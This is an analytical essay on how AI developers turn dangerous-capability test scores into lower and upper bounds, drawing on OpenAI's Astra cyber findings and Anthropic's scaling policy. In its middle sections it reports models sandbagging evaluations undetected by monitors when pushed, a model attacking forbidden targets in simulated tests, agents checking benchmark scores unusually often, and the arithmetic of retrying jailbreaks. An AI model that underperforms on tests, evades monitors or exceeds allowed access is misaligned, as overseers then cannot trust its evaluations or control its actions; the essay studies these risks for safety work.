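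In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After more tests, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026), on September 1, that Astra met the threshold. This was the first time it had placed a model at that level. A positive finding is easier to support than a negative one, because it still holds if better testing would have shown more capability.

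OpenAI's summary of the finding is a little weaker than the framework's definition. The framework requires exploits "of all severity levels" against many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The September announcement describes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, "with the right tools and access", and "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person to guide some of the steps would fit the announcement but not the definition. Since the announcement is a paraphrase for a general audience, the difference may mean nothing. It would matter if another developer used the looser wording to decide whether its own model had met the same threshold.

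Astra's biology results depart from the framework in a way that is easier to measure. Astra scored 63% on the test of practical know-how, and OpenAI's adjusted figure is 90%, which means that 27% of its answers were refusals or evasions. Section 3.1 calls for a version of the model with a negligible rate of safety-based refusals on such tests. Either this version didn't meet that standard, or many of the 27% weren't safety-based refusals.

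OpenAI's adjustment does follow another part of the framework. If a model is sandbagging, meaning that it performs differently in tests than it would in real conditions, testers should either overcome the problem or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored. The adjusted figure of 90% is such a bound. It is above the indicative threshold of 80%, while the unadjusted figure of 63% is below it, so the choice of figure determines whether the result crosses the threshold. Testing a version of the model that answered all the questions would have made that choice unnecessary.

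Section 3.1 also asks for the highest-capability settings, and practice can fall short of that too. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it ran its default evaluations on the standard setting and generally treated the safety results as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more parallel computing for each answer. For the earlier GPT-5, it also tested the Pro setting in biology, because the model was near the High threshold and the extra computing could raise some scores. If Pro customers can get better results than the testers did, the standard score is still a lower bound for those customers, but it no longer approximates the most an adversary among them could get from the model.

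Government testers sometimes say which capability they did not measure. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results, which came from models without cyber safeguards, don't reflect performance in public deployment.

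## Which capability should a given decision rest on?

AISI's warning matters because people use the same result to make different decisions. A network manager deciding whether to replace old equipment and a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights need to know different things about the model, so a score that is reliable for one decision may be misleading for the other.

### What a score can settle

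Let $T$ be a capability threshold, $C$ the true value of the capability that the threshold refers to, and $L$ a valid lower bound on $C$. If $L$ is at or above the threshold, then

$$C \ge L \ge T$$

and the model has crossed it. Nobody has to argue about whether the testers tried hard enough, because better elicitation could only raise the result.

This works only if $L$ is a bound on the quantity that the threshold refers to. Suppose the threshold is that novices can complete 50% of some planning tasks with the model's help. If expert testers score 70% with a version that never refuses, that doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold. It would if the threshold were 50% for the most that anyone could do with the model.

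A lower bound $L$ below the threshold $T$ does not show that the model is below the threshold. If the tests missed an amount $m$, the model's capability is $C = L + m$, which is below the threshold only if $m < T - L$. With a score of 30% and a threshold of 50%, the developer has to argue that the tests missed less than 20 percentage points. If it can defend a largest plausible value of $m$, adding that to $L$ gives an estimated upper bound, $U$. If $U < T$, the developer can conclude that the model is below the threshold. If $L < T \le U$, the evidence doesn't show whether the model has reached the threshold, but the developer still has to decide what to do.

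### Matching the capability to the decision

| Decision | Capability it should rest on |
|---|---|
| Does a model on the company's own servers need special safeguards? | What attackers could get without them, up to the next test |
| Are those safeguards good enough? | What attackers could get in spite of them |
| Is it safe to publish the weights? | What anyone could get, with present and future methods |
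| Is it safe to let the model work inside the company? | The most the model could do from its position there |
| Is a safeguard or a rule worth its cost? | Real-world success, with and without the model |

Publishing the weights calls for the most caution because the developer can't take them back and safeguards are little help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) warns in a footnote that tests of safeguards may be impossible to pass once the weights are public, since fine-tuning probably removes the safeguards easily. The developer therefore has to show that the model would be acceptable without safeguards, even after outsiders have had time to improve it.

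"Future methods" needs an end date, though, or every model again has the same maximum. A sensible one is when attackers can freely get something better, since a new trick for an old model then adds little. That may be soon. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If that lag persisted, a developer considering publishing a leading model would be most concerned with methods that people might invent in the next half-year or so. But AISI cautions that the lag doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. Developers could also abuse the argument, each justifying a release by pointing to the others.

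If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can test it again, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. It can therefore reasonably plan for the attackers it will face between now and the next test, plus the time it would need to respond. This reasoning fails for harm that the developer can't undo, because withdrawing a model doesn't recall a weapon design that somebody has already obtained from it. Theft of the weights would have the same effect as publishing them, so a decision about how well to guard them should also allow for future methods.

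*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes whether a model needs safeguards from whether its safeguards work. Developers test the model's capabilities without safeguards to judge whether it needs them. Red teams then try to get past the safeguards. The developer may give them extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser filters, because a real attacker might work much harder than the red team.

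Results of this second sort also depend on the number of tries. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI adds other safeguards, including automatic classifiers and stricter treatment of risky accounts, partly to stop people from trying repeatedly.

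Weighing costs against benefits calls for real-world success. If $N$ people a year attempt an attack, each success does harm $H$, and their success rate is $q_1$ with the model and $q_0$ without it, the extra harm from the model is

$$N\,(q_1 - q_0)\,H$$

Suppose 200 people try each year, each success does $10 million of damage, and the model raises their success rate from 1% to 2%. The extra harm is $20 million a year, so a safeguard that costs $100 million a year isn't worth it. Someone who used a test score of 78% for $q_1$ would put the extra harm at more than $1.5 billion a year and conclude that the safeguard is worth it. AISI gives reasons to expect a large gap between test scores and real success rates in hacking. Mathur reports that, according to AISI, an attacker would still have to get into the network and avoid or outpace its defenders.

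Nobody knows $q_1$ for the most serious attacks, and the first such attack may happen before officials have a good estimate. Some decisions can be made without one, such as the advice Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave after the Zero Energy results. Engadget reports that it told organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A lower bound on maximum capability is enough to justify that advice, because the precautions are worthwhile against human attackers too.

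### How hard should testers try?

Shah and colleagues describe the aim of elicitation as finding the score a model could probably reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and computing as a motivated attacker would use. They point out that testers have no clear stopping point, because there is always some way to improve a model's performance. A cautious developer could put in more effort than the attacker would, counting the quality of the effort as well as the quantity. Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety. They leave open how much effort is appropriate.

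They are right that there is no natural stopping point, as AISI's rising scores at 50 million tokens suggest. Whether their doubts about outdoing the attacker hold depends on who the attacker is. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a developer can easily spend more than a lone criminal would. Outdoing a state may be impossible, which is a different objection from saying it is wasteful. The objection about waste applies best to attackers in between, such as a criminal group with millions of dollars, because a developer could outspend them only by taking skilled people away from other safety work.

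If testers try only as hard as the attacker would, their score may be higher or lower than what the attacker could get, so they need a larger margin before they can rule out a threshold. With a larger margin, developers will put safeguards on more models that don't need them. Suppose an extra month of elicitation costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of showing that a model doesn't need a $10 million safeguard. The expected saving is $3 million, so the month is worth paying for.

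Extra effort is wasted when it can't change the decision. Once a model has scored above the threshold, or the developer has decided to apply the safeguards anyway, the testers would do better to work on the safeguards. But in the remaining cases, Shah and colleagues warn that somebody may discover a technique after release and show that the model went out without enough protection. They cite Project Naptime as an example of how much a technique can add.

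### Turning a score into an upper bound

The simplest method is a fixed safety margin. If the threshold is 60% and the developer believes its tests understate the model's capability by at most 25 points, it acts on any score of 35% or more. Some developers express the margin in effective compute or in months instead, to leave themselves time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold.

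A margin is only as reliable as the evidence for its size. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that, in the policy's first year, it did not design its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised. It couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. Some of its tests also left out basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk from both shortcomings to be low.

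A forecast range replaces the single margin with a spread of possible values. Some evaluation builders think strict guarantees about all future methods are unachievable, so they propose probabilistic predictions. Testers would predict what an attacker could get from the model with a stated budget by a stated date, for instance by spending $1 million on improving it over four years. If the upper 95% limit of the prediction crossed the threshold, the developer would treat the model differently. To make such predictions, testers would record the money, staff time and computing they had used, estimate what ten or a hundred times as much would add, and check their earlier predictions against what happened.

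Suppose a model completes 60 of 200 hacking tasks, a score of 30%, and the threshold is that a certain kind of criminal group could complete 60%. With earlier models, such groups' best results six months after a test were 12 points above the testers' score on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Sampling error on 200 tasks adds a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Together they come to

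$$\sqrt{8^2 + 3.2^2} \approx 8.6$$

and the upper 95% limit for the next six months is

$$30 + 12 + 1.645 \times 8.6 \approx 56\%$$

The limit is below 60%, and the forecast gives the model about a 2% chance of reaching the threshold.

This conclusion assumes that the tasks are independent, that the next six months will resemble earlier ones, and that the gains follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the gains is 12 points instead of 8, the limit rises to 62%, and the developer can no longer rule out the threshold.

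The bell curve is the weakest assumption. Naptime added 66 points to GPT-4 Turbo's first-attempt score, and under the curve in this example, the chance of a gain that large would be less than one in a hundred billion. If the developer instead allows a 5% chance of a jump that size, the total chance of reaching the threshold is about 7%, which is too high for a 95% rule. Such forecasts will be fairly reliable if extra effort brings steadily smaller gains, but not if new methods often bring large jumps. Testers can find out which is the case only by keeping records over many models and methods.

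### When no human attacker sets the limit

A model that acts against its developer's wishes has no budget or skill level that testers could copy. It may behave well in the test, then become dangerous because of something it meets in real use. To bound that danger, the developer builds and tests a stand-in for the model that is at least as dangerous as the real one might turn out to be. Redwood Research calls this generalization-bounding elicitation, as distinct from human-bounding elicitation, which uses a red team to represent human attackers.

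One way to build it is to train the model to help with every request and then prompt it to cause as much harm as it can. The developer has to list the reasons a model might underperform, such as an aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of imitating people when a different approach would work better, and argue that the training has removed them. General reluctance probably appears during this training, so the developer can train it away. A model that held back only on a few important tasks might continue to do so.

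The other way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous kind of task, with some tasks for training and others for the test. The argument then holds only if a model that would hold back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks, and if the training removes the habit. The first condition is doubtful if there are only a few tasks, because the most important one may appear only in the test. The second fails if human graders can't tell poor work from good, which becomes more likely as models outdo people. It may also fail because the best strategy for a model can be one that no person would demonstrate. On one research benchmark, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.

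Researchers can test these methods on models they have deliberately made to underperform, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with passwords. Redwood Research sees several limits to such tests. A model that underperforms for its own reasons may do so by a different mechanism, and it might also underperform in the test itself. Researchers can check only for abilities they already know the model has.

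When Redwood Research wrote its post, it thought models were too weak to underperform selectively, and that developers might avoid some of the difficulty by showing this. That argument is harder to make now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions, so the result is about what Astra can do when pushed and isn't evidence that it underperforms unprompted.

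OpenAI's tests of whether a model breaks the rules give evidence about how it tends to behave. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A record like Astra's puts no limit on what a model could do if it tried. It is also weaker evidence than it looks for a widely used model, which carries out millions of tasks. If a developer ran 100 such tests and saw no attempts, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate would still be nearly 3%.

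Decisions about containment should therefore rest on the most the model could do with the tools, access and time it has. Developers need to make these decisions early, because the danger of unauthorised action arises during development as well as after release, as OpenAI notes. Nobody has a trustworthy upper bound on what a strong model could do, so the developer can reduce the risk more reliably by limiting the model's access than by relying on low scores.

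### Acting without proof

When the evidence leaves open whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can wait for proof that it has or take precautions in the meantime. Section 3.3 of version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required precautions. Unless the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided that a written report had made the case that the threshold was far enough away, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" it, applying the stricter safeguards and testing whether the model needed stricter ones still. In the notation used here, Anthropic would act when $U \ge T$, without waiting for $L \ge T$. Anthropic expected that there might be a substantial period in which it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor satisfy itself that they weren't.

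In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards although it had not determined whether the model needed them. It said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. The safeguards used some extra computing and sometimes blocked harmless requests, but Anthropic could accept both while it went on testing.

The rule only postpones the need for an upper bound, because the developer still has to rule out the next threshold. That proved hard for AI research. Version 2.2 treated a model as below the thresholds for automating research if it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks taking two to eight hours. This test can't rule out the thresholds once models can do such tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was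 becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it wouldn't rely on that judgement alone.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the earlier versions had committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under such a commitment, failing to rule out that a model has crossed a high threshold could be extremely expensive, so a company has a strong incentive to find that its model is just below the threshold.

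OpenAI applied the same kind of rule to Astra. On August 7, after a few days of tests, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Without waiting for a final finding, it tightened security, monitored all use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It also told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On August 18, OpenAI still referred only to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

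By September 1, Astra had built a complete attack on a hardened browser, which escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. In a separate test on recent browser flaws, it found and used two previously unknown ones. OpenAI had earlier been unable to establish an upper bound below the threshold, and it now had a lower bound that it placed above the threshold. The precautions had been in force for more than three weeks by then, and a developer that waited for proof would have gone without them during that time.

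Failures on other tests don't cancel these successes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the elite ones in a test of finding unknown flaws in real systems. That result matters only for judging how widely the ability extends. OpenAI's September announcement refers to exploits across "many well-protected systems", but its examples come from a browser and an operating system, so outsiders have to take the wider claim on trust. A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal, and that condition doesn't mention many systems.

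A rule of this kind could end up applying to every strong model, since no test can rule out everything. Astra's users bear some of the cost, because OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending networks. Whether precautions are worthwhile depends on how the cost compares with the harm. If safeguards cost $K$ and would prevent harm worth $H$ on average if the model has crossed the threshold, they are worth having when the probability $p$ that it has crossed satisfies

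$$p > \frac{K}{H}$$

If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of harm, the developer should use them whenever the model's chance of reaching the threshold is above 1%. The hacking model in the forecast example had about a 2% chance, so it should have had the safeguards even though it passed the 95% rule. A developer should choose its confidence level by comparing the cost of safeguards with the harm they would prevent, and 95% will often be too low when that harm is catastrophic.

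### What a lower-bound claim should state

Readers can't match a score to a decision if the published claim leaves out what the score is a lower bound on. A usable claim states the task, the metric, the actor, the actor's access to the model and the target, the budget, the date of the methods and the statistical confidence.

Take the claim, which Engadget attributes to AISI, that the Zero Energy results show the models' minimum capabilities. A reader can't tell from it whether a customer with a ChatGPT account could do the same, or whether the result would hold for another company's network. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a complete version would be:

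> With methods available by December 2026, a person inside the Zero Energy network who has no login credentials can get GPT-6.2 Astra to complete the attack in a single run at least 78% of the time, with no human help and no internet connection. This assumes the person has the model without its cyber safeguards, has software as good as AISI's, and can pay for runs as long as the longest in the test. The median run cost $168. The 78% is a lower bound at 95% confidence, based on 12 successes in 12 runs and assuming the runs are independent.

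The 78% applies to repeated attacks on this one network. Twelve runs against the same target provide no statistical confidence about other targets, however consistent they are. The claim is also limited to attackers already inside the network, which AISI hadn't intended. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network in the next version, and could then publish a separate lower bound for each kind of attacker.
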